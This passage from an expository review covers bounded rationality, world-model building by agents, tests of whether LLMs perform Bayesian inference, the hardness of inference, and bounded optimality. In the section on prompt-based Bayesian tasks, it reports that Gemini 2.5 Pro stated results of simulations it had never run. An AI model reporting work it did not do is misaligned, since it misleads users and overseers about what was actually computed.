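An agent that writes a new program for every task repeats much of its work. It can instead keep useful pieces in a library. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, model a learner of this kind. It hears melodies and stores each as a short program made of instructions such as "rise three steps from D" and "repeat B four times". For each piece π of a program, it tries to minimise

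$$\text{number of wrong notes}\;+\;\beta\times\text{length of }\pi$$

where β is higher if memory is scarcer. The length depends on the library, because the learner can refer to a stored piece instead of spelling it out.

The learner also has two computational budgets. The search budget limits how many candidate pieces it considers, and the backtracking budget limits how many earlier pieces it can revise. Suppose it hears D, E, F, B and settles on "a rising scale", which gets the last note wrong. If three more Bs follow, a learner that can backtrack may replace that description with a rise of three notes followed by four Bs. In simulations, a larger search budget helped only a little once the library was good, while a larger backtracking budget kept improving the results.

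The learner has a local library for the current melody and a global one for all melodies. It proposes a piece π with probability

$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;n_{\text{loc}}(\pi)+\alpha_{\text{loc}}\,n_{\text{glob}}(\pi)+\alpha_{\text{loc}}\,\alpha_{\text{glob}}\,H(\pi)$$

where the n's count how often it has used π before, H(π) is the probability of inventing π from scratch, and the α's set how readily it looks beyond each library.

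Suppose both α's are 1 and the learner invents a certain pattern with probability 1 in 1,000. With empty libraries, encoding the pattern takes about 10 bits. If the learner instead starts a new melody with 99 uses in its global library, nine of them of this pattern, the pattern's probability is about 0.09 and encoding it takes only 3.5 bits. An equally simple pattern that is not in the library now has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and takes 16.6 bits, up from about 10. What the learner hears first therefore affects what it can easily learn later.

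Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 96 people, who learned five melodies, recalled them and predicted how they would continue. When people made mistakes, they often turned a melody into one that a shorter program could produce. Such mistakes were about five times as common as wrongly repeating earlier notes. The model with two libraries fit 53 people best, and a version with only a global library fit 21 best. The experiment did not vary the order of the melodies to test its effect, so the effect of order remains a prediction in this study. The model also has no penalty for maintaining a library, which can keep growing.

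### Deciding what to keep

A bounded agent has to remove things from its library as well as add them. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose a criterion they call *representational empowerment*. It measures how many different and predictable ways the agent's models could develop from here:

$$\max_{P(U)}\; I(U;\,Z_T\mid Z_0=z)$$

where z is the agent's present model and library, U is a sequence of T edits, and $Z_T$ is the result. For example, if four possible edits reliably lead to four different results, the value is 2 bits. But different models can be equally useful, so the experiments compare results by which goals the agent can achieve with them. If all four achieve the same goals, the value is zero.

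When the agent invents its own vocabulary, it can't list all possible edits. A program called the Curator therefore gives each candidate σ an approximate score:

$$q(\sigma)\sum_{g}\big[p(g\mid M+\sigma)-p(g\mid M)\big]\;-\;\lambda c_\sigma$$

Here q is the estimated probability that the candidate is valid, p is the agent's success rate on a test goal g, and $\lambda c_\sigma$ is a penalty for size. Suppose q is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.5. A general rule for fetching keys that raises success on each of three goals from 0 to 0.8 scores 1.66. A rule for picking up an object from one particular square, which raises success on one goal from 0 to 0.5, scores −0.05, so the Curator discards it.

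In one experiment, 70 people had to work out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. Before each test, they chose whether to measure the result coarsely, at medium precision or finely. Finer measurements distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium precision 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. The share of medium choices rose over the four tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than expected information gain did. People who chose medium more often also achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24.

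The evidence that representational empowerment helps was clearer in simulated learners. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.70 for recovering the causal structure of new tasks when they used it to choose precision, compared with 0.43 when they used information gain and 0.38 when they chose at random.

Dai and colleagues then compared the Curator with WorldCoder in two grid-world games, where a language model proposed the vocabulary. They also tested a "Hoarder", which received proposals the same way the Curator did but kept every one that worked reliably.

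| | BabyAI | Zelda |
|---|---|---|
| Curator's success on new tasks | 47% | 48% |
| Hoarder's success on new tasks | 3% | 6% |
| Curator's library | 8.0 KB | 4.4 KB |
| WorldCoder's library | 18.3 KB | 7.1 KB |

The Curator did better than WorldCoder on new tasks and when it returned to old ones. It also used about 20 to 30% fewer language-model tokens. WorldCoder did better only at carrying its knowledge to the next Zelda level during training. These results come from three runs per method, and Dai and colleagues consider them preliminary.

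The Hoarder's failure suggests that a smaller library can work better as well as save memory. But the criterion depends on the goals the agent uses to test its candidates. In one BabyAI task, the agent had to put certain objects next to others, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. None of the Curator's test goals involved a relation between two objects, so the concept "next to" could not qualify for the library. The criterion also rewards only achieving goals, so a concept that improves forecasts without helping with any goal would score nothing.

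### Adding details just in time

A person planning a route through a cluttered room doesn't seem to model every object in it. One explanation is that people choose the best simplified model before they plan, but they would first have to plan with all the objects to know which ones are safe to leave out.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this. Its simulated person starts with an almost empty model and imagines moving toward the goal. At each step, it looks slightly ahead along the imagined path and adds any obstacle there, so it never considers obstacles on routes it doesn't imagine taking. It gradually forgets obstacles that are no longer relevant.

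This account was tested on existing data from people planning routes through small mazes. In two experiments, the walls were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them. The correlation between the model's predictions and how often people looked at each wall was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in the other. For the account in which people optimise their simplified model, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.74. The two accounts performed about equally well on a memory test, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

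This is good evidence that people add details as they need them, at least when they can look again. The maze stays in view and acts as an external memory, so people lose little by leaving out a wall. An agent that has discarded past observations can't go back to them when it needs a detail.

### Do the answers agree?

The answers in the tug-of-war table are consistent because they all come from one joint distribution. Answers from programs that an agent writes at different times may not be. Suppose the agent uses the program above to judge whether Kay is strong, and gets 0.86. Later it writes a new program to forecast the rematch and leaves out laziness. In that program, Kay could have won only by being strong while Avery was weak, so Kay is certain to win again. No choice of the two probabilities in the original program would give both a 0.86 chance that Kay is strong and a certain win in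 the rematch.

The Model Synthesis Architecture avoids this within a tournament by answering all eight questions with the same program. It writes a new program for the next tournament without checking it against the old one. The experiments do not show whether people's answers would agree across tournaments.

WorldCoder, Pinductor and CASSANDRA each keep one model for many decisions, so each system's forecasts agree with one another until it revises the model. WorldCoder aims for code that reproduces every stored transition, so successive versions agree about the past, but the number of stored transitions keeps growing. Pinductor has no such safeguard. When Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request 50 times, it returned an exactly correct model of the block-stacking task 36% of the time, and the first three replies contained three different programs. Two copies of the agent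 with the same evidence could therefore make different forecasts. Scoring the candidates reduces this variation but does not remove it, because Pinductor picks its final model at random from those with nearly the best score.

A shared library helps, because "strong" can then mean the same thing in every program. The agent must also carry over what it has learned about Kay. If it carried over only the separate probabilities that Kay and Avery are strong, its forecast for the rematch would change from 0.65 to 0.66. This change is small, but it could be large when the evidence makes two variables strongly correlated.

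The agent could also keep several programs and answer every question with the same mixture of them, so that its answers agree. It could use the marginal likelihoods from rejection sampling to set the weights. But every program would need variables for every question the agent might ask, and the programs these systems write on demand are small because each covers only a few questions.

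## Do trained neural networks already build such models?

WorldCoder and similar systems write their models as code that a person can read. A neural network can forecast without writing such code, as language models do when they predict the next word of a text. Yet Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a network trained on sequences from many sources comes to forecast as a Bayesian mixture over those sources would.

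### How training can stand in for Bayes' rule

The argument starts by showing that the mixture has the lowest expected log loss. Suppose a trainer picks a source θ with probability P(θ), and the source produces a sequence x. The expected loss of a forecaster π is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log \pi(x)] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

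The right-hand side equals the entropy of P plus the KL divergence D(P‖π), so it is lowest when π is P, the mixture.

The second step replaces the sum with random samples. The trainer repeatedly draws a source and a sequence from it, then adjusts the network's weights to lower its log loss on that sequence. The network receives the sequence but not which source produced it. When the sources are the fair and weighted coins in the box, 62% of the training sequences that begin with heads come from weighted coins, and 68% have heads again on the second flip. The best forecast for heads after one head is therefore 0.68, which is also the Bayesian answer. No one has to calculate a posterior, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect it.

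The third step concerns memory. Like any agent with a fixed memory, a recurrent network computes its forecast and its new memory state $m_t$ from only the latest observation and the old state:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

If the forecasts match the mixture's after every history, the state must be a sufficient statistic for prediction. Researchers call this *amortised* inference because the network does most of the computation during training and afterwards needs only one short computation per observation.

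The conclusion holds only if the network can represent the mixture's forecasts, its memory is large enough, and training finds the best weights. Ortega and colleagues tested the idea by training a network of 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted the network's memory states, they saw a grid much like a table of the numbers of heads and tails. However, training does not force the network to store as little as possible, and two training runs can produce different memory states. The argument also does not guarantee good forecasts on sequences longer than those in training.

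### The training data act as the prior

A network of this kind can't recognize a type of coin that was missing from its training, just as a reasoner with a fixed list of hypotheses can't recognize one missing from its list. Suppose every bias is equally common among the training coins. About 79 of the 100,000 training sequences then begin with nine alternating tosses that start and end with heads, and about 43 of those continue with another head. The network therefore learns to treat the alternation as a coincidence, and its best forecast for tails is 5/11. If 1% of the training sequences had come from alternating coins, half of them starting with heads, the best forecast for tails after the same nine tosses would be 0.93.

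The variety of sources in the training data also matters. Suppose a network has been trained on only two types of coin, one fair and one weighted. If it then sees a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, it should eventually give heads a probability of about 0.5, because the fair coin is the closer match of the two. A network trained on coins with every bias should get close to 0.3. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors, but that this depends on their training.

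Most language models use a type of network called a *transformer*. A standard transformer works from its whole input so far instead of a fixed-size memory, so the first two steps apply to it, but the third doesn't apply in the same way. Nobody can write down the sources of a language model's training text or their frequencies, so researchers have to test whether its forecasts are Bayesian by examining its behavior.

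### Is learning from the prompt Bayesian?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for Bayesian behavior using data whose order carries no information. A Bayesian's forecasts for such data have the *martingale property*, which means that imagining further observations doesn't change the forecast on average. For example, a learner with a uniform prior who has seen three heads in four tosses forecasts heads with probability 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, these average 2/3.

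Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data, had them generate further observations, and checked whether the models' forecasts drifted more than a Bayesian's would.

| Data | Observations shown | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models stayed in the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
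| Gaussian readings | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

As a Bayesian learner sees more tosses of a coin, its uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks at a known rate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

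The long runs are weaker evidence than they look, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues limited the length of their runs for this reason, but the failures on Gaussian readings occurred in fairly short runs.

A forecaster can also fail such a test and still be accurate. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but that a forecaster's total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's. Suppose a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.50, and a network gives it 0.48 or 0.52 depending on the order of the earlier tosses. If the true probability is 0.50, the network's expected loss is only about one bit higher over a thousand tosses. For an agent that aims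 to forecast accurately, this loss matters more than the failed test.

The models in these tests also answered without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compares language models with and without reasoning on invented protein classification problems. The prompt gives the prior probabilities of eight protein classes and the probabilities that link each class to the results of six experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right class averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior.

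In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. These results confirm the older finding for quick answers, but they also show that some language models can do Bayesian inference from a prompt. The prompt supplied the complete probabilistic model, so the experiment did not test whether language models can invent one.

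The study also checked whether a model's probabilities for related events obey the basic rules of probability, such as adding up to one. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Consistency seems to depend on having the earlier answers in the prompt, which is a problem for an agent that sometimes has to clear its prompt.

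*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the martingale test to questions where no exact posterior is available. It measures whether a model's initial opinion predicts how that opinion will change as the model reasons. If confident opinions tend to become more confident, the model is probably entrenching them instead of responding to evidence. But a model that always raised its probability by 0.1 would score as well as a Bayesian, because the change wouldn't depend on its initial opinion.

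### Belief states inside the network

Researchers can also look for the posterior inside a network. They use *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes at random and each change produces a symbol. An observer who knows the process can calculate a *belief state*, the posterior probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

The belief state can contain more information than the forecast of the next bit. For example, a process might repeat the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the pattern gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer still gives a probability of 1/2, but now knows that the next bit is the random one and that the bit after it must be 0.

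In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and the probe recovered that shape from 64 activations. The shape disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so fitting the probe did not by itself produce it.

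Another process in the same study produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit forecasts explained only 31%. The network therefore kept information that is useful only for later forecasts, although it was trained only to predict the next bit.

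*Beliefs in feedback* by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) suggests how a network can compactly store beliefs about a complicated world. If an observer starts with independent beliefs about agents that respond to one another's actions, and it sees every action, its beliefs stay independent, so it can store a separate belief for each agent. For ten independent components with three hidden states each, a joint belief takes $3^{10}-1 = 59{,}048$ numbers, while separate beliefs take 20.

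Small transformers trained on two such agents kept the two beliefs apart. Probes recovered each belief with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the activations for one agent's belief with those from a different history. The network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what a Bayesian with the substituted belief would predict, so the network was using this representation. The method did not work for some of the processes they tried.

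The saving can disappear if the observer sees only a summary of the actions. For example, suppose two hidden switches are each on with probability 1/2, and an observer learns only that they are in the same position. Each switch is still on with probability 1/2, so storing a separate belief about each would lose the fact that they match.

These experiments don't show that a transformer can work within a fixed memory, because the transformers had the earlier symbols available at every step. A belief state is enough for forecasting once the process is known, but an agent that later revises its model of the process needs other information from the past.

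### Sources that were not in the training data

The small transformers learned the same processes that they later had to forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside a network on whether it can also form a model of a process it has not encountered before. The researchers gave six ordinary language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Each language model had to work out the process from the sequence while keeping track of the hidden state.

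The forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes on the last 5,000 letters recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the activations the probes had identified also changed the forecasts, and putting in an unrelated belief made them much worse.

The models' forecasts were less impressive than the probe results. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts matched those of a forecaster that knows the process but uses only the last k letters, with a median k between 3.4 and 4.7 in each of the four families of processes. On ten of the 20 processes in two of the families, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than a forecaster that uses only the last letter. A probe for one process could also read the beliefs of related processes better than it should have, so some of what the probes found was probably general information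 about recent letters.

The researchers also chose processes that these language models predict well, so the results don't show how often a model succeeds on an unfamiliar one. And a new hidden Markov model is somewhat like ordinary text, which has many hidden states, such as the topic of a paragraph or whether a quotation is still open. The study is good evidence that a trained network can identify a new member of a broad, familiar class, much as a network trained on coins with every bias can learn the bias of a new coin. The argument from log loss gives no guarantee for sources outside such a class, where the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalise.

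### What capable agents must know

Training on tasks other than prediction might also produce a world model. *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals, an outsider can reconstruct the rules of its environment from its choices alone.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability p. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then have at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed, or turn right first and then have more than k succeed. A perfect robot picks the likelier option. If it turns right when k is 29 and left when k is 30, p must be about 0.3. The experimenter can repeat this for every action and every possible result.

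The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of fully visible states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n stages with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.3, with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 201 stages, the error is at most 0.05. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.003, which is three times the probability itself, so a capable agent may still be badly wrong about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a recoverable model.

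In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the full state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so after its first choice the agent can achieve them by moving at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

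We can learn little from these theorems about how an agent builds models while it operates. The robot's first turn reveals its estimate of p before it has pushed the door in that trial, so it must already have had the estimate. The theorems don't show how it got that estimate or whether it could revise it if the hinges rusted. They also recover only a single number for each transition, with no measure of how sure the agent is. An agent could make the same choices after pushing the door ten times as after pushing it ten thousand times.

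### Games with unexplained rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing whether an agent can build a model as it acts. It consists of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover.

A player that has lost access to its early moves can't check a new rule against them, so its score may depend on how it records the game as well as on its ability to think of rules. Unless the test limits the player's memory, we can't tell from a high score how well it would play with a fixed amount of memory. We also can't tell from the score how much the rules of these games differ from those of games in the training data.

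The score also measures whether the player acts successfully, not how accurate its probabilities are. Suppose a switch always opens a door, and one player gives this a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.99. If neither has a better option, both press the switch and get through, even though the first player's log loss is 0.74 bits each time and the second's is only 0.01.

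## What can optimal inference mean for a limited reasoner?

The two players in the last example act equally well, although one gives much better probabilities. Whether a limited agent has reasoned well therefore depends on the standard we use. So far, that standard has been Laskey's ideal mixture. Even an agent with the right model may fall short of it, because working out what the model implies can take too long.

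### The cost of exact and approximate answers

A *Bayesian network* is a model that gives each variable a table of probabilities, which depend on the values of a few other variables called its parents. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

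One of those problems is to decide whether any setting of a logic circuit's inputs makes its output true. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that Cooper's result holds because a network can encode such a problem. If each input is a fair coin and each gate is a variable whose parents determine its value, the output is true with probability above zero exactly when some setting of the inputs makes it true.

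An agent can get rough answers with little computation when there is no evidence to take into account. It can run the model forward 2,000 times and count how often an event occurs. Its estimate will be within 0.05 of the true probability at least 95% of the time, however many variables the network has.

Evidence makes even rough probabilities hard to compute. Suppose an alarm sounds if a circuit with 30 random binary inputs outputs true, or if there is a fault, which has a probability of $10^{-18}$. The agent hears the alarm and wants to know the probability of a fault. If no setting of the inputs makes the circuit output true, the probability is 1. If at least one of the billion or so settings does, the probability is at most about one in a billion. An estimate with a guaranteed error below 0.4 would distinguish these cases, so computing one is at least as hard as determining whether any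 setting makes the circuit output true.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the general result in 1993. As Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* states it, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below 1/2 on every network unless all those other problems also have fast solutions. This holds even with a single observed variable and at most three parents per variable. Always answering "one half" already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Methods that use random numbers face the same barrier, under a similar assumption.

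### What worst-case hardness implies

These theorems rule out a fast method that is reliable on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard. A chain of 100 hidden states with three values each has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations. Because each state depends only on the one before, an agent can work along the chain with about nine multiplications per step instead of checking every combination.

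Kwisthout lists several conditions that make inference manageable. Exact inference is fast if the network is close enough to a tree (measured by its *tree-width*) and each variable has few values. Rejection sampling is fast if the evidence is not too improbable. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that sampling is also efficient if there are only a few observed variables and no value's probability changes by more than a fixed factor when its parents change. The alarm network breaks this last condition because each gate's output is certain once its inputs are known. Such near-certain relationships are common in models that an agent writes as code, which may limit how far the methods in earlier sections can scale.

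Psychologists who model the mind as Bayesian often reply to the hardness results that people only approximate the ideal. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply is not enough, because approximation can be hard too. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, meaning the most probable assignment of "true" or "false" to a set of hypotheses. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum. It is also hard to find one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.01.

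Yet approximate methods often run quickly and perform well in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these methods succeed only on a restricted set of inputs, for which the problem is tractable. A researcher who claims the mind solves such a problem should therefore identify the restriction and give reasons to think it holds.

This argument is less discouraging for an agent that builds its own models than for one that must use the model it is given, because the first agent can favor models it can compute with. But limiting itself to such models may make its forecasts less accurate. For example, a tree-shaped model is easy to use but will forecast badly if the important dependencies form loops.

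### Closeness to the ideal

Laskey's yardstick defines how well an agent reasons by how close its forecasts are to those of the ideal mixture. The best argument for this definition is that the target is unique. For a given prior, no other forecast has a lower expected log loss. Laskey's search-and-revise agent can also reach the target eventually, if it keeps all its data.

Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that approximating the ideal can be the wrong strategy, because simple non-Bayesian rules sometimes do better with the same resources. Suppose an agent's posterior is evenly divided between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. The ideal forecast is 1/2, with an expected loss of one bit. An agent that can make only one random draw from the posterior, and forecasts with whichever coin it drew, loses 1.74 bits on average,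 while an agent that does no inference and simply forecasts 1/2 loses one bit.

The agent in the example matched the ideal forecasts exactly without doing any inference, so the example counts against imitating the ideal *procedure* but not against measuring an agent by the ideal *forecasts*. Levy (2023) raises a different objection in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*. He thinks it is a mistake to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, on any reasonable understanding of approximation. The hardness results lend this some support. If a method isn't guaranteed to get close to the right answer, its resemblance to a Bayesian calculation is not evidence that its answers are nearly right.

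A more serious problem is that closeness doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. A chess program that works through every line of play will choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

### The best program for the machine

An obvious remedy is for the agent to choose its computations as carefully as its actions. But choosing computations also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the original problem. They propose to judge the agent's whole program instead. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is how well the machine performs in environment E when it runs program l, a *bounded-optimal* program is

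$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\,\in\,L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

The comparison includes everything that depends on the program, such as how long it takes to act and what information it discards. The main advantage of this standard is that the machine can always meet it, because the best program is by definition one that the machine can run.

Hellman and Cover's work on telling two coins apart comes close to solving a problem of this kind, with memory as the only limit. But there is no best rule for their ten-state machine, because lowering the chance of leaving an end state always reduces the long-run error. If the agent has a limited lifetime, there is a best rule, which depends on the length of that lifetime.

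A memory limit can also change which behaviour is best. Russell and Subramanian give an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only stable outcome for players with unlimited memory. If the players have few enough memory states relative to the number of rounds, they can reach a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate.

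The view that inference is a means to an end has a longer history. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes Alan Turing's remark that a logical system permits many steps at each stage, and that the choice among them distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Icard's example is a waiter with three dishes for a table of three. Once the waiter knows who ordered the first dish and who ordered the second, many conclusions follow, but the useful one is where to put the third.

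Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt bounded optimality to the study of people. For a single decision, the best mental procedure h is the one that maximises

$$E[\text{utility of the result}] - E[\text{cost of the time and mental resources used}]$$

Suppose someone must choose between two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of being right. The person can't calculate these probabilities, but can draw mental samples from the distribution and choose the majority answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and each sample subtracts 0.02 points.

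| Samples | Chance of being right | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

One sample is best, although more samples would bring the person closer to the ideal answer, which is right 70% of the time. Several researchers have used calculations like this to explain why people often seem to decide from very few guesses. Davis objects that these calculations usually take the penalty for each sample for granted. Drawing an unbiased sample from a posterior can take as much computation as finding the exact posterior, as the alarm example suggests, and in that case the penalty of 0.02 is unrealistic.

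Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved the maximisation already, and they don't assume that people solve it themselves. They offer the theory as a method for deriving testable models of the mind, not as a new norm for judging people. The derived optimum doesn't always describe what people do. In simple perceptual tasks, for example, people gather more evidence before deciding than would maximise their reward rate.

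Das defends bounded optimality as the right goal for designing agents but identifies two difficulties. It is not obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and finding the best program for them is usually intractable. The first difficulty is the bigger problem here because the environment E plays the same role as the prior over Ω, so the designer still has to decide in advance what kinds of world the agent might meet.

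### Choosing what to represent

Davis thinks researchers have concentrated too much on algorithms and too little on what the algorithms operate on. They usually fix a model and look for the most efficient way to compute with it, although a different model of the same task might be far easier to use.

His example is an observer who watches a shopper take a few steps and has to predict the next one. The observer might store a table of probabilities for the next step after each possible path, or it might model the shopper's goals, such as getting the ingredients for a recipe, and work out where someone with those goals would go. Suppose the shopper has six sub-goals with ten possible values each, and the observer has seen seven steps, each in one of four directions.

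| Method | Work if the path had a probability of 1 in 100 | Work if it had a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the path in a table | 1 step | 1 step |
| Add up all combinations of sub-goals | 1,000,000 calculations | 1,000,000 calculations |
| Draw one answer by rejection sampling | 1,400 random choices | 14,000,000 random choices |

The figures for rejection sampling assume 14 random choices per run. Enumeration adds up the combinations to get exact probabilities, while rejection sampling gives a single random answer, so the comparison also depends on how much accuracy matters. Which algorithm is better depends on the model and the evidence, because enumeration takes exponentially more computation as sub-goals are added, and rejection sampling takes more when the evidence is surprising.

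The table of paths is by far the quickest, but it needs 16,384 rows for a single shop and is useless in the next one. A model of the shopper's goals takes less memory and carries over to other shops. The observer can also improve it with evidence from elsewhere, such as what the shopper orders in restaurants. Davis therefore proposes to score a representation r by how well the best algorithm a performs with it, averaged over the tasks t that the agent expects:

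$$\sum_t P(t)\,\max_a\big[\text{reward}(a,r,t)-\text{cost}(a,r,t)\big]$$

This comes close to the criterion for choosing small worlds that Savage said he could not state. It is only a partial answer, because Davis leaves the full theory for later work and the formula only ranks representations that the agent already has. A learner that has only tables of paths will not discover from the formula that shoppers have goals. But the proposal corrects a bias in the usual approach, where an agent always starts from the ideal model of a task and considers leaving variables out only after it has spent memory and computation on them.

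### Expected utility minus an information cost

Another approach measures effort by how far an agent has to move from its default behaviour. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, derive it from three requirements that connect utility with probability. Utilities are real numbers, they add up (apart from a constant) when events combine, and a more probable event has a higher utility. Only one kind of formula satisfies all three:

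$$U = \alpha\log P + \beta$$

with α greater than zero. The resulting rule for choosing an option x, starting from default probabilities $P_0$, is to pick the distribution P that maximises

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \alpha\,D(P\,\|\,P_0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(x)\propto P_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\alpha}$$

The constant α is the amount of utility deducted per unit of information. Suppose a commuter takes two roads equally often out of habit, one with utility 3 and the other with utility 1. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the options compare as follows.

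| Policy | Expected utility | Information cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the habit | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Take the better road 88% of the time | 2.76 | 0.33 | 2.43 |
| Always take the better road | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.31 |

The best policy still takes the worse road 12% of the time. This drops to about 0.03% if α falls to 0.25 and grows to 38% if α rises to 4.

The best argument for the rule is that it unifies maximisation of expected utility with Bayesian inference. As α approaches zero, the rule becomes maximisation of expected utility. It becomes Bayes' rule when α is 1, the options are hypotheses, and the utility of each hypothesis is the log probability of the data under that hypothesis. In that case, the quantity to be maximised is the negative of the variational free energy.

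However, the information cost can be very different from the amount of computation required. In the alarm example, if the agent's default is to treat a fault and a true output as equally probable, the information cost of becoming certain of either is at most 0.69α, however long it takes to work out which is right. Calculating P(x) also requires the utility of every option, and an agent that knew these could take the best one. The rule seems more suitable for limits on communication or storage, where bits are scarce, than for limits on computing time.

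### Beliefs that no efficient strategy can exploit

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about things an agent could calculate. The trillionth decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so each possible value has probability 0 or 1. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed a standard called *logical induction* for agents that have not done the calculation.

One standard treats an agent's probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if a statement is true. An agent that gives the statement a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell the ticket for 0.3 units. The agent trades with programs that run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent meets the standard if no trader can exploit it.

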